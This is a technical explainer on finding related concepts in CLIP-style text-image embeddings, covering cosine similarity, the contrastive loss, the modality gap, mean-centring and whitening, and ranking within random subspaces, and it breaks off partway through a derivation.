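# Finding related concepts in text-image embeddings: random subspaces, orthogonalisation and cosine similarity

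## How text-image embeddings are compared

A text-image embedding is a vector, a list of several hundred numbers, that a model assigns to a text or an image. Texts and images share one vector space, so a program can compare a word with a photograph or another word using simple arithmetic. Photo search works this way. Researchers also use the space to find related concepts, for example by looking up which words have vectors near the one for "coffee".

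Two embeddings are usually considered close when the angle between them is small. The cosine of that angle, called their cosine similarity, is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and -1 when they point in opposite directions. Sorting a word list by cosine similarity to a query is quick and often gives sensible results, but it reduces every kind of relation between two concepts to one number. Other methods split the comparison into parts, for instance by comparing the vectors within a subspace, or by removing one concept from the query and searching again.

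### CLIP and its training objective

The standard example of such a model is CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which OpenAI released in 2021. Radford, Kim and colleagues trained it on 400 million captioned images from the internet (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). CLIP consists of two neural networks. An image encoder turns an image into a vector, and a text encoder turns a caption into a vector with the same number of entries. The vectors have 512 entries in the small version, ViT-B/32, and 768 in the larger ViT-L/14.

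Nothing in the design of the two networks makes their outputs comparable. Training does that, through the cosine

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert},$$

where $u\cdot v$ is the dot product (multiply matching entries and add up) and $\lVert u\rVert$ is the length of $u$. At each step the training program takes a batch of $N$ images with their captions, embeds all of them and scales every vector to length 1, after which the cosine is just the dot product. It then computes the cosine of every image with every caption. Of these $N^2$ pairings, $N$ are correct. With $v_i$ for the image vectors and $t_i$ for the caption vectors, the quantity to minimise is

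$$\mathcal{L}=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{v_i\cdot t_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{v_i\cdot t_j/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{v_i\cdot t_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{v_j\cdot t_i/\tau}}\right].$$

The first fraction is the probability of picking the right caption for image $i$ from the batch, and the second is the probability of picking the right image for caption $i$. The loss falls when correct pairs have higher cosines than incorrect ones. The temperature $\tau$, learned along with the encoders, controls how strongly differences in cosine affect these probabilities. At $\tau = 0.01$, the lowest value Radford and colleagues allowed, a candidate whose cosine is 0.05 higher than another's is $e^5$, or about 148, times as probable.

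This is why cosine similarity is the natural first measure. The loss depends on the embeddings only through their cosines, and the original lengths drop out. Ordinary distance would add nothing, because for vectors of length 1 it gives the same ranking: $\lVert u-v\rVert^2=2-2\cos(u,v)$. (Whether the cosine is also what matters inside the model is another question.)

### Encoders in use in 2026

CLIP's training recipe is still in use. The French company Mistral trained its open encoder with CLIP's loss on a pool of about 7.6 billion image-text pairs. *Clipstral* (2026), the paper on that encoder, compares it with open encoders from Google (SigLIP 2, TIPSv2, EmbeddingGemma 2), Meta (MetaCLIP 2, Perception Encoder), NVIDIA (C-RADIOv4) and Alibaba (Qwen3-VL-Embedding). Other encoders, such as the one described in Google's *Gemini Embedding 2* (2026), run only on their owners' servers.

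Some of these differ from CLIP in ways that matter for neighbour searches. SigLIP's loss, as given in *LeVLJEPA* (2026), treats each of the $N^2$ pairings as a separate yes-or-no decision that depends on the cosine plus a constant, so captions no longer compete for an image. SigLIP 2 adds other kinds of training tasks, including predicting masked content, according to *The Spatial Blindspot of Vision-Language Models* (2026). In *EmbeddingGemma 2*, Schechter Vera, Dua and colleagues (2026) describe a single network for text, images, audio and video. Its loss also compares queries with other queries and pushes unrelated ones apart, so unlike CLIP's loss, it trains some text-to-text cosines directly.

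### The standard neighbour search

To find the neighbours of "coffee" among other words, a researcher goes through these steps:

1. Choose a vocabulary, for instance a few thousand common nouns. Nothing outside it can turn up as a neighbour.
2. Put the query and each vocabulary item into a template such as "A photo of a {label}."
3. Run every resulting phrase through the text encoder.
4. Scale each vector to length 1.
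5. Take the dot product of the query's vector with each of the others, sort, and read off the top of the list.

The template is used because captions on the internet are seldom a single word. It also helps with ambiguity, though not reliably. Radford and colleagues encountered ambiguity with "crane", which names both a bird and a machine among the classes of the image collection ImageNet, and "boxer", a dog breed whose name the text encoder can encode as the athlete. On ImageNet, the plain template raised accuracy by 1.3 percentage points over the bare label, and averaging the embeddings from 80 different templates added another 3.5 points. A list of neighbours can therefore change with the wording of the template, even when the concepts stay the same.

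Some researchers correct for the template afterwards. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, use CLIP's embedding space to find which parts of another network respond to a concept. They subtract each part's cosine similarity with the empty template from its cosine similarity with the concept, so that resembling "a photo of a" doesn't raise a part's score.

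A concept vector can come from either a phrase or a set of images. Nguyen, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Cross-Modal Transfer of Hierarchical Concept Structure in CLIP Embeddings*, distinguish encoding a phrase such as "image of a dog" from averaging the embeddings of many dog photographs. The average includes whatever the photographs have in common, such as grass and leashes, while the phrase's embedding reflects what the text encoder learned from captions.

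### Words and images as queries

The same five steps work when the query or the vocabulary consists of images, but how directly CLIP's training shapes the cosines depends on what is being compared. The loss uses cosines between text and images, as word-to-image search does. It has no term that compares two captions or two images.

Mistretta, Baldrati and colleagues (2025), in *Cross the Gap*, regard it as a serious defect that the training loss compares images with texts but not images with images or texts with texts. Two captions that each make an angle of 60 degrees with the same photograph may coincide or lie 120 degrees apart, and that photograph's contribution to the loss is the same in either case. When they converted image queries into text-like vectors, and text queries into image-like ones, retrieval improved on more than fifteen datasets.

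Herzog and Wang (2026), in *Reevaluating the Intra-Modal Misalignment Hypothesis in CLIP*, answer that no image depends on a single caption. In a space of $d$ dimensions, an image's cosines with $d$ linearly independent caption vectors give a system of linear equations that determines the image's vector, and the angles between images follow from their vectors. The same algebra applies with words and images exchanged, so word-to-word cosines are not arbitrary, but this does not show that they agree with human judgement.

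Cosine similarities between words in CLIP partly match human judgements, but with a lot of noise. In *Contrastive Visual Semantic Pretraining Magnifies the Semantics of Natural Language Representations*, Wolfe and Caliskan (2022) correlated cosines from CLIP's text encoder with human ratings of word pairs. For the top-layer vector from which CLIP computes its text embedding, the rank correlation was 0.73 on RG-65, which has only 65 noun pairs. It was 0.45 on WordSim-353, which tests relatedness, and 0.34 on SimLex-999, which tests similarity in a stricter sense.

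Herzog and Wang repeated a simple test on photographs of cats and dogs. Searching with text gave a retrieval score of 99.3 out of 100, and searching with a photograph gave 87.1. DINOv2, a model trained on images alone, scored only 81.8, so the fact that CLIP isn't trained to compare images with each other is unlikely to be the explanation. Herzog and Wang attribute the lower scores to the ambiguity of a photograph as a query. A picture of a dog on a sofa resembles a picture of a cat on a sofa, so a ranking can reasonably put them close together.

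Scores from the three searches should not go into one list. Image and text embeddings occupy separate regions of the space (the modality gap), so two images usually have a higher cosine than an image and a matching word. *Static Content First, Dynamics on Top* (2026) reports that even frames from different video clips have an average cosine of 0.47 or 0.66 in CLIP, depending on the dataset, before mean-centring (subtracting the average embedding).

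### Projection and residual

Methods that go beyond the plain ranking split a vector into parts. A subspace is the set of all vectors made by scaling and adding some chosen directions. One direction gives a line through the origin, and two give a plane. The projection of a vector onto a subspace is the part of the vector that lies in the subspace, and the residual is what remains after subtracting the projection.

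For a single concept vector $c$ of length 1, the projection of $u$ is $(u\cdot c)\,c$ and the residual is

$$r=u-(u\cdot c)\,c.$$

The residual is at right angles to $c$, since $r\cdot c=u\cdot c-u\cdot c=0$. For a subspace with several directions, one first replaces them by vectors $q_1,\dots,q_k$ of length 1 that span the same subspace and are at right angles to each other. Then

$$Pu=\sum_{i=1}^{k}(q_i\cdot u)\,q_i,\qquad r=u-Pu.$$

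All the vectors at right angles to the whole subspace form its orthogonal complement, which is where residuals lie. In a 512-dimensional space, the complement of a 10-dimensional subspace has 502 dimensions. Because projections and residuals are at right angles, the dot product of two vectors splits cleanly:

$$u\cdot v=Pu\cdot Pv+r_u\cdot r_v.$$

For vectors of length 1, then, the cosine is a sum of two contributions, one from the subspace and one from its complement.

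Three dimensions are enough to see what this can do. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the first axis stands for being a drink, the second for belonging on a breakfast table and the third for everything else, and let

- coffee = (2, 2, 1)/3
- beer = (2, 1, 2)/3
- mug = (1, 2, 2)/3

Each vector has length 1, because its squared components sum to (4 + 4 + 1)/9 = 1. The cosine of coffee with beer is (4 + 2 + 2)/9 = 8/9, and with mug it is (2 + 4 + 2)/9 = 8/9, so the standard search ranks beer and mug equally. But the drink axis contributes 4/9 to the cosine with beer and only 2/9 to the cosine with mug.

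Projecting out the drink axis leaves residuals of (0, 2, 1)/3 for coffee, (0, 1, 2)/3 for beer and (0, 2, 2)/3 for mug. After rescaling, the cosine similarity of coffee is 4/5 = 0.80 with beer and 6/√40 ≈ 0.95 with mug, so mug is now clearly closer to coffee. Projecting out the breakfast axis instead makes beer closer by the same margin.

Real embeddings do not come with labelled axes, but the formula works just as well along a slanted direction such as a word's own vector. Removing beer from coffee gives

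$$\tfrac{1}{3}(2,2,1)-\tfrac{8}{9}\cdot\tfrac{1}{3}(2,1,2)=\tfrac{1}{27}(2,10,-7),$$

and its dot product with beer is (4 + 10 - 14)/81 = 0. Its length is about 0.46, so more than half of the original length has gone. Replacing a vector by its residual in this way is called orthogonalisation.

### What counts as a related concept

Beer and mug are both related to coffee, but not in the same way. At least five relations come up when people read lists of neighbours:

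| Relation | Example | What links the two |
|---|---|---|
| Synonym | sofa, couch | same meaning |
| Category | dog, wolf | same kind of thing, or one a kind of the other |
| Part | wheel, bicycle | one belongs to the other |
| Typical companion | dog, leash | they occur together in a scene or activity |
| Shared look | basketball, orange | similar shape or colour, no link in meaning |

Psychologists and linguists call the category relation taxonomic, or often just "similarity". *Semantic Relatedness and Taxonomic Word Embeddings* (2020) calls the companion relation thematic and defines it as occurring together in events or scenarios in complementary roles. Research on words rarely covers shared appearance, but it has to be included for a space that a model learned from pictures.

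Cosine similarities between CLIP embeddings follow categories fairly well. Nguyen and colleagues tested whether a broad concept such as "dog" lies closer to its own subtypes than to concepts on other branches of WordNet, a dictionary that arranges nouns in a hierarchy. When they used averaged embeddings of ImageNet photographs as concept vectors, 2.95 per cent of the concepts on other branches broke this order in CLIP ViT-L/14, against about 33 per cent when they shuffled the hierarchy. Text embeddings followed the order only after training. The researchers attribute this to the caption "dog" appearing with pictures of both labradors and corgis, which pulls the vector for "dog" towards the middle of the group.

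In *Do Vision Models Encode Object-Level Semantic Relatedness?*, Lee, Lee and Kim tested how well 20 vision models, including CLIP-style encoders, match related pictures. They gave each model a query picture, a related picture and an unrelated one with a similar colour or shape, and counted how often the related picture had the higher cosine similarity to the query. It did so more often for objects in the same category than for objects that commonly appear together. The models made more errors when the unrelated picture had a similar shape than when it had a similar colour.

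Better training might narrow that difference, but one ranking still could not serve every purpose. A search for things of the same kind as coffee should rank beer above mug, but a search for things that go with coffee should rank mug first. A single score per pair can produce only one of these orders. *Bridging Natural Language Processing and Psycholinguistics* (2023) notes that cosine similarity does not separate the two relations.

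In *Disentangling Similarity and Relatedness in Topic Models*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how well a single score captures both similarity and relatedness, using text-only embeddings and 659 word pairs that people had rated for both. Cosines from an OpenAI text encoder had a rank correlation of 0.35 with the similarity ratings and 0.18 with the relatedness ratings. For a score based on WordNet, the correlations were 0.62 and -0.37, which suggests that a score can rise with one while falling with the other. A network with a separate output for each had correlations of 0.67 and 0.51. Some of that gain must come from its training on labelled word pairs, which the plain cosine did not have, so the comparison does not isolate the benefit of using two scores.

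Measuring the cosine inside a subspace is another way to favour one relation. Herzog and Wang embedded "a photo of x" for the ImageNet class names and found the directions along which these vectors vary most. They then compared images only within the subspace spanned by the top directions, which had half as many dimensions as the full space. For CLIP ViT-B/32, this raised the average image-to-image retrieval score over 13 datasets from 41.6 to 49.0. With the larger ViT-L/14, however, the projection lowered scores by 2.3 points when the task was to find street scenes with the same weather, and by 1.0 point for the same time of day, because it removed some of the background information those searches needed.

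## Where a plain cosine ranking misleads

Ranking by raw cosine similarity can give a poor list even for someone who wants only one kind of relation, partly because of where CLIP places its vectors and partly because of the vocabulary. Subtracting the average embedding takes one line of code and removes part of the problem. Two theoretical papers question whether cosine similarity can reliably reflect meaning at all.

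### A large shared component

CLIP's embeddings do not spread out in all directions around the origin. If they did, two unrelated ones would be roughly at right angles. In *The Double-Ellipsoid Geometry of CLIP*, Levi and Gilboa (2025) studied the output of the ViT-B/32 encoders, before scaling to length 1, on the captioned photographs of the MS-COCO validation set. The images form one thin shell and the captions another. Each shell is an ellipsoid, because the vectors vary more along some directions than others, and neither is centred on the origin. The length of the mean image vector is 0.94 times the typical distance of an image from that mean. For captions the ratio is 1.03.

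A shared mean raises every cosine. Write two embeddings as $u=m+a$ and $v=m+b$, where $m$ is the mean and $a$ and $b$ are the deviations from it. Then

$$u\cdot v=\lVert m\rVert^2+m\cdot a+m\cdot b+a\cdot b.$$

Only the last term compares the two items' deviations from the mean. Over random pairs, the terms containing $a$ or $b$ average out to zero, so the average cosine is about $\lVert m\rVert^2/(\lVert m\rVert^2+s^2)$, where $s$ is the typical length of a deviation. With Levi and Gilboa's ratios, this is about 0.47 for two images and 0.51 for two captions. A cosine of 0.5 between two captions is therefore not evidence that they are related.

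If every candidate got the same bonus, the ranking would not change. For a fixed query $u$, the first two terms are indeed the same for all candidates, but $m\cdot b$ is not. A candidate that points in the direction of the mean tends to score well against any query. Levi and Gilboa measure this tendency with what they call conformity, the average cosine of an embedding with the other members of a set of $N$:

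$$C(v_j)=\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{k\neq j}\cos(v_j,v_k).$$

On MS-COCO, conformity has a correlation of 0.9998 with the cosine between $v_j$ and the mean vector, for both images and captions. This follows mostly from algebra, because for vectors of length 1, the average dot product of $v_j$ with all members equals the dot product of $v_j$ with their average. Levi and Gilboa leave out $v_j$ and take the mean before scaling, but this makes little difference because vectors in a thin shell have nearly the same length. A single dot product with the mean therefore predicts how easily a word will get onto other words' lists.

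Captions with high conformity are generic, such as "A picture of some food on a plate", while those with low conformity are specific, such as "A vintage yellow refrigerator surrounded by wood cabinetry". Levi and Gilboa attribute this to the training loss. A generic caption fits several photographs in a batch, but the loss treats all except one as wrong, so placing the caption near the mean, at a moderate cosine to everything, limits the penalty. To support this, they shifted the image embeddings along the line between their mean and the origin and found that the loss was lowest close to the original position. Conformity is computed from the embeddings, not from how often a theme occurs in the training data, so the link to frequency is less certain than the geometry.

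Search results can contain hubs, which are items that turn up for many unrelated queries. *NeighborRetr* (2025) reports how often each image in a test collection was among the 15 nearest to a text query in CLIP. Some images were among the nearest for many queries, while many others were for almost none.

### The modality gap

Because of the modality gap, the image shell and the caption shell do not overlap. Levi and Gilboa could separate every image in MS-COCO from every caption using only two of the 512 coordinates. The gap is so wide that, according to *When Text and Images Don't Mix* (2024), the names of ten image classes have higher cosines with arbitrary dictionary words than with photographs of those classes.

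In *One Geometry, Different Outcomes*, Sharma and Saxena (2026) found that the gap between image and text embeddings was close to a simple offset. Across 23 pairings of a CLIP or SigLIP encoder with a dataset, a single direction accounted for 94.4 to 99.9 per cent of the squared distance between the image mean and the text mean.

Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision–Language Embeddings*, trace the gap to concepts that occur in only one medium. A photograph and its caption share much of their content, and the researchers assume that a concept found in both media should have the same average squared strength in each. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an embedding as a weighted sum of a few vectors ("atoms") from a learned dictionary, and added a small reward for giving an image and its caption similar weights. In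 six models, most atoms were active for both media and represented concepts such as colours, objects and actions. A few very strong atoms were active only for images or only for text.

Deleting the one-medium atoms nearly closed the gap, but moving the two means together did not, because the two sets of vectors still had different shapes. This is compatible with Sharma and Saxena's result, since one direction can account for nearly all the distance between two means without accounting for how the vectors spread around them. Dhimoïla and colleagues say the deletion does not harm performance. Their index of lost recall was 0.021 or less in five of the six models, but it was 0.125 for CLIP ViT-B/32, which is harder to treat as negligible. They also worked with the autoencoder's reconstructions, which keep 74 to 89 per cent of the variance in the embeddings.

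Researchers disagree about why the modality gap exists. *Closing the Modality Gap Aligns Group-Wise Semantics* (2026) attributes it mainly to the contrastive loss, which preserves a separation already present before training. Levi and Gilboa suggest that the gap is useful because an ordinary photograph can have an unusual caption, and separate regions allow the image and caption to be at different distances from the mean.

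The gap matters little in a search among words alone, because all the candidates are on the same side of it. Herzog and Wang found no harm to image-only tasks. They found nearly the same gap in SigLIP and SigLIP 2, although SigLIP 2's training compares images with images.

### Rephrasings and look-alikes

*CRCE* (Xue, Moroshko and colleagues, 2025) studies how to make an image generator forget a concept, which requires knowing which other phrases mean the same thing and which ones it should still be able to draw. Its example lists the cosine similarity of "dog" with 15 phrases for dogs and 15 for other animals. When all 30 are ranked by cosine, the top three are "family dog" (0.921), "pet dog" (0.920) and "pooch" (0.917). Phrases for dogs take eight of the first ten places, so someone looking for concepts related to dogs would learn very little from the ranking.

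The amount of crowding depends on the vocabulary. Here a language model had supplied the phrases because they name dogs. A list of common nouns might contain only one of these phrases, "puppy". A larger vocabulary makes the crowding worse because it contains more ways of saying the same thing.

When images contain words, a cosine ranking can also place similar spellings above similar meanings. *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone* (2026) reports a test of image encoders, including those of CLIP and SigLIP 2, on pictures of printed words. Every encoder placed a word closer to one that differed by a single edit than to a synonym, and none reliably placed synonyms closer than antonyms. Two words that differ by one letter share most of their pixels, so the result does not prove that the encoders recognise spelling. It also does not apply to CLIP's text encoder, which does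 not process the shapes of letters. The result is a reason for caution when a vocabulary includes photographs of signs, labels or book covers.

### "Dog", "cat" and "guide dog"

The figures from Xue and colleagues also contain some odd distances. A selection:

| Phrase | Cosine with "dog" | Euclidean distance | Rank among 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| family dog | 0.921 | 0.397 | 1 |
| cat | 0.912 | 0.419 | 4 (tied) |
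| pig | 0.891 | 0.466 | 8 |
| wolf | 0.873 | 0.503 | 13 |
| guide dog | 0.855 | 0.539 | 19 |
| hound | 0.838 | 0.570 | 21 |
| domestic cat | 0.821 | 0.598 | 24 |
| dhole | 0.718 | 0.752 | 30 |

"Dog" is closer to "cat" and "pig" than to "guide dog". This is a practical problem for Xue and colleagues, because a method that erased everything within a certain distance of "dog" would remove cats and pigs before guide dogs.

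Whether the order is wrong depends on which relation is meant. Cats and dogs are both common pets, while a guide dog brings to mind a harness and a blind person. But the choice of relation does not explain the gap between "cat" and "domestic cat", which mean nearly the same thing. Their cosines with "dog" differ by 0.091, more than the 0.057 between "cat" and "guide dog". The dhole, a wild dog from Asia, comes last. The wording and rarity of a phrase seem to affect its cosine about as much as its meaning does, though one query and 30 phrases are too few to be sure. All 30 cosines lie between 0.72 and 0.92, as expected if the vectors share a large mean.

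Cosine rankings of photographs can mislead in a similar way. In their original cat-and-dog test, Mistretta and colleagues kept only the photographs that CLIP matched better with the caption for the correct animal, such as "a photo of a cat". Some of the remaining dog photographs still had higher cosines with cat photographs than with other dog photographs. Herzog and Wang, who repeated the test, found the same overlap between classes in SigLIP and SigLIP 2.

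### Cosines that depend on arbitrary scaling

In *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) argue that cosines between learned embeddings can be arbitrary. They study linear models for recommending films or products, in which the dot product of a user's vector and an item's vector predicts the user's interest in the item.

Suppose two items have the vectors (1, 1) and (1, -1), which are at right angles. Now multiply the first coordinate of every item by 3 and divide the first coordinate of every user by 3. All the predictions stay the same, but the items have become (3, 1) and (3, -1), and their cosine has gone from 0 to 0.8. In matrix form, with user vectors as the rows of $P$, item vectors as the rows of $Q$ and any invertible diagonal matrix $D$,

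$$(PD)(QD^{-1})^\top=PQ^\top.$$

If the training objective depends only on the product, its value is the same for every scaling. Steck and colleagues show that in one special case an allowed choice of $D$ makes the cosine between any two different items exactly 0. In their simulation of 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five clusters, several reasonable scalings gave very different patterns of similarity.

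The argument does not cover linear models whose objective penalises the size of the user vectors and the item vectors separately, because this fixes the scaling and makes the cosines unique. It also does not apply to CLIP in this form. Zhao and Li (2026), in *Low-Interaction-Rank Learning*, prove that if a model scales both encoders' outputs to length 1, only rotations and reflections applied to both sides leave all its scores unchanged, and these do not change any angle. Steck and colleagues recommend training on the cosine as a remedy, which is what CLIP does.

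They conjecture that deep networks have similar or larger problems, because regularisation in each layer affects the scale of the final coordinates, but their proofs do not cover this case. Even a uniquely determined cosine can weight the directions unhelpfully, and this weaker point does apply to CLIP.

### What a cosine-based space cannot represent

Kang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Is CLIP ideal?*, ask whether perfect encoders could solve CLIP's known problems. They set four requirements for a space of length-1 vectors that a program compares by cosine:

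- It represents which things are in an image.
- It represents which attribute belongs to which thing.
- It represents where things are.
- It represents negation.

They argue that a space that meets the first requirement cannot meet any of the others.

The argument about attributes starts with an image that shows two things, with concept vectors $x_1$ and $x_2$. The image's own vector $p$ should have a high cosine with these two and low cosines with the other concepts. Kang and colleagues therefore choose the $p$ of length 1 that maximises

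$$p\cdot x_1+p\cdot x_2-\sum_{j\ge 3}p\cdot x_j=p\cdot\Big(2x_1+2x_2-\sum_{j}x_j\Big).$$

If the vectors of all the concepts are assumed to add up to roughly zero, the best $p$ points along $x_1+x_2$. But a sum does not depend on how its parts are paired. If attributes add up in the same way, a red cube with a blue ball and a blue cube with a red ball both become red + cube + blue + ball, so the two images have the same vector.

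The assumption about the sum does not fit CLIP, whose mean is far from zero, but dropping it changes little because the extra term is the same for every image. The maximisation is a bigger weakness, because Kang and colleagues define the first requirement as a set of inequalities, for example that an image of a cube and a ball is closer to "cube" than to "dog". A vector slightly away from the optimum can still satisfy these inequalities, and a slight displacement is enough to tell the two images apart. For attributes, the proof therefore shows that the best possible space for content cannot represent pairings, but it does not rule out a space that represents both to some degree.

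CLIP fails in the ways Kang and colleagues describe. A search engine based on it returns yellow coats for the query "not a yellow coat". The argument hardly affects neighbour lists for single nouns, which need only the first requirement. It matters for phrases that contain a negation or several objects, because if the encoder gives two such phrases the same vector, no later processing of that vector can separate them. Kang and colleagues instead train a small network on the table of cosines between the separate vectors for words and image patches.

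### Mean-centring and whitening

Mean-centring deals with the shared component directly. With $\mu$ as the average embedding, each vector $u$ becomes

$$u'=\frac{u-\mu}{\lVert u-\mu\rVert},$$

and the search continues as before. Images and texts need separate means, because a single mean would lie between the two clouds and leave the gap in place.

Whitening also evens out the spread. Some directions vary much more than others across the vocabulary, and these dominate the cosine even after centring. Let $\Sigma$ be the covariance matrix, the average of $(x-\mu)(x-\mu)^\top$ over all embeddings $x$. Whitening replaces $u$ by $\Sigma^{-1/2}(u-\mu)$, which has the same variance in every direction. The cosine becomes

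$$\frac{(u-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(v-\mu)}{\sqrt{(u-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(u-\mu)}\,\sqrt{(v-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(v-\mu)}}.$$

*The Hyperspherical Geometry of CLIP Latent Space* (2026) identifies this as a Mahalanobis cosine, a cosine that accounts for the covariance of the data.

A made-up vocabulary of four words illustrates both steps. The first coordinate measures being a drink and the second measures belonging at breakfast. The words are coffee = (9, 6), beer = (9, 4), toast = (1, 6) and hammer = (1, 4). Subtracting the mean, (5, 5), gives the centred vectors (4, 1), (4, -1), (-4, 1) and (-4, -1). The variances are 16 and 1 and the covariance is 0, so whitening divides the first coordinate by 4 and leaves the second unchanged.

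| Cosine of coffee with | Raw | Centred | Whitened |
|---|---|---|---|
| beer | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0 |
| toast | 0.68 | -0.88 | 0 |
| hammer | 0.74 | -1 | -1 |

The raw ranking places hammer above toast because hammer points closer to the direction of the mean, even though it shares nothing with coffee. Centring corrects the order, but toast still scores far below beer because the drink coordinate varies four times as much as the breakfast coordinate. Whitening makes the two shared properties count equally. This isn't necessarily an improvement, since the larger spread may reflect a difference that matters more.

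Centring and whitening both depend on the collection used to estimate $\mu$ and $\Sigma$. In a vocabulary of animals, the mean contains whatever animals have in common, and centring removes it. Whitening also needs more words than centring does. With fewer than 513 words in a 512-dimensional space, $\Sigma$ has no inverse, and with only slightly more, whitening magnifies directions that contain mostly noise. The usual precaution is to add a small constant to the diagonal of $\Sigma$. Whitening also fails some of the control tests described under "Telling related concepts from chance matches".

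The measured benefits are uneven. In Sharma and Saxena's experiments, centring each modality raised classification accuracy by 2.47 percentage points on average. It raised the ranking score for searches over mixed collections of images and texts by 0.169 on a scale from 0 to 1, but average recall fell by 0.014 in ordinary text-to-image and image-to-text searches. *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails* (2026) reports that, with templates written for each dataset, the effect on classification ranged from a loss of 4.2 points on photographs of flowers to a gain of 4.1 on satellite images. With a generic template, the gain on the satellite images reached 15.3 points.

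Centring differs from projecting out the direction of the gap. When Sharma and Saxena projected out that direction and rescaled the vectors to length 1, classification accuracy fell by 9.14 points. Subtracting just the fixed offset along that direction from the image queries changed 27 per cent of the predicted labels, even though accuracy fell by only about 2 points.

*IsoCLIP* (2026) reports a related test of whitening, applied to the weights of the layer that produces CLIP's image embeddings rather than to the embeddings themselves. This raised the average image-to-image retrieval score from 40.9 to 42.6, while the paper's proposed method reached 45.1.

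All these tests involve images, so they do not show how much either repair improves a list of related words. A more elaborate method should still have to beat the centred and whitened rankings, because it may be removing the shared mean unintentionally. Levi and Gilboa's ratio for captions implies that a typical text embedding has a cosine of about 0.72 with the text mean. Projecting out almost any word would then remove about half of the mean's squared length along with the word's own meaning. If the list improves, the cause may be mostly the removal of the mean rather than of the word's meaning.

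## Comparing concepts inside random subspaces

Cosine similarity adds up agreement over the whole space, so two words whose embeddings are very similar in a few dozen dimensions can still end up far apart in the ranking. One way to search for such partial agreement without knowing where it lies is to pick a subspace at random, rank the vocabulary within it, and repeat with other subspaces. This is easy to program, but with the most natural way of picking the subspaces, it mostly doesn't find relations that the full cosine averages out. A short geometric argument explains why.

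No published test of the method on CLIP appears to name a model, a vocabulary and the neighbours found. The arguments for and against the method rely on derivation and on research into random projections in other fields, where people use them to shrink data. The cosines in the examples below are assumed, not measured from a model.

### The procedure

With $d$ for the number of entries in an embedding (512 in the small CLIP) and $k$ for the dimension of the subspace, the steps are:

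1. Scale the query and every vocabulary vector to length 1, after mean-centring if wanted.
2. Draw $k$ vectors of $d$ random numbers each from the standard normal distribution.
3. Make them orthonormal, that is, of length 1 and at right angles to each other. To do so, subtract from each vector its projection onto the earlier ones and rescale what is left. The results are the columns of a matrix $Q$.
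4. Multiply every embedding by $Q^\top$, which leaves $k$ numbers per word.
5. Rank the vocabulary by the cosine of these short vectors,
$$\cos_Q(u,v)=\frac{Q^\top u\cdot Q^\top v}{\lVert Q^\top u\rVert\,\lVert Q^\top v\rVert}.$$
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 with new random numbers, perhaps a few hundred times, and combine the results.

To combine the results from different draws, one can average a word's cosine over all draws, take its highest cosine in any draw, or count the draws in which it ranks first (or in the top ten).

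The division by the lengths in step 5 matters because the projections don't have length 1, even though the original vectors do. *Sign-Full Random Projections* (2018) points out that the plain dot product of two projections, once corrected for the smaller dimension, has its largest error when the two vectors are identical. With $k=32$, the estimate for two identical vectors would typically miss the true value of 1 by 0.25, but dividing by the lengths removes this error completely.

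A random projection can also reverse the order of two candidates, and *Node Similarities under Random Projections* (Tadić, Becker and Neville, 2024) gives a formula for the probability of this when the ranking uses dot products. For candidates with cosines of 0.80 and 0.70 to the query and 0.56 to each other, the probability of a reversal is 27 per cent at $k=32$. Ranking by cosine instead roughly halves that probability.

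They also tested both measures on Wikipedia pages, representing each page by a vector of its links, reduced to 256 dimensions. They sampled 900 of about three million pages, split equally between pages with few, a moderate number of and many links, and ranked these against each other. A score of 1 means the top ten are as good as before the reduction. Cosines scored 0.90 for pages with many links and 0.999 for pages with few. Dot products did as well in some cases, but fell to 0.60 for pages with many links under one way of scaling the vectors, and to 0.33 for pages with few links under another. Dot products would lose less accuracy on CLIP vectors of equal length, but there is no reason to skip dividing by the vectors' lengths.

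### Three kinds of draw

Steps 2 and 3 give every $k$-dimensional subspace the same chance, so they produce what can be called uniform draws. Two other kinds are about as easy to program:

- A coordinate draw keeps $k$ of the embedding's own $d$ entries, chosen at random, and ignores the rest.
- A concept draw takes the embeddings of $k$ randomly chosen words as the directions and makes those orthonormal. The comparison can then use the projections onto their span or the residuals outside it.

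These differ in what they can add to the cosine ranking. (Choosing the directions for their meaning is a separate method, which belongs under "Subspaces and concept lists learned from data".)

### Why uniform draws lead back to the cosine

The matrix $P=QQ^\top$ projects a vector onto the subspace. Averaged over all uniform draws, it cannot favour any direction, because every direction is equally likely to lie close to the subspace. The average must therefore be a multiple of the identity matrix $I$. The diagonal entries of $P$ always sum to $k$ and those of $I$ to $d$, so

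$$\mathbb{E}[P]=\frac{k}{d}\,I,\qquad \mathbb{E}[Pu\cdot Pv]=\frac{k}{d}\,u\cdot v.$$

For $k=32$ and $d=512$, the average dot product inside the subspace is one sixteenth of the original for every pair of words, so ranking the pairs by this average gives the same order as ranking them by the original dot product.

This covers averages of dot products, but a rotation argument covers much more. Suppose dog and wolf have a cosine of 0.8, and so do coffee and mug. Some rotation of the space carries the first pair exactly onto the second, and it carries each subspace to another that was equally likely to be drawn. Anything computed from a single pair inside random subspaces therefore has the same distribution for dog and wolf as for coffee and mug, and that distribution depends only on the pair's original angle.

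A higher original cosine also shifts the whole distribution upwards. Write $v=u\cos\theta+w\sin\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between $u$ and $v$, and $w$ has length 1 and is at right angles to $u$. Let $h$ be the part of $Pw$ at right angles to $Pu$. The angle $\varphi$ between the projections then satisfies

$$\cot\varphi=A\cot\theta+B,\qquad A=\frac{\lVert Pu\rVert}{\lVert h\rVert},\quad B=\frac{Pu\cdot Pw}{\lVert Pu\rVert\,\lVert h\rVert}.$$

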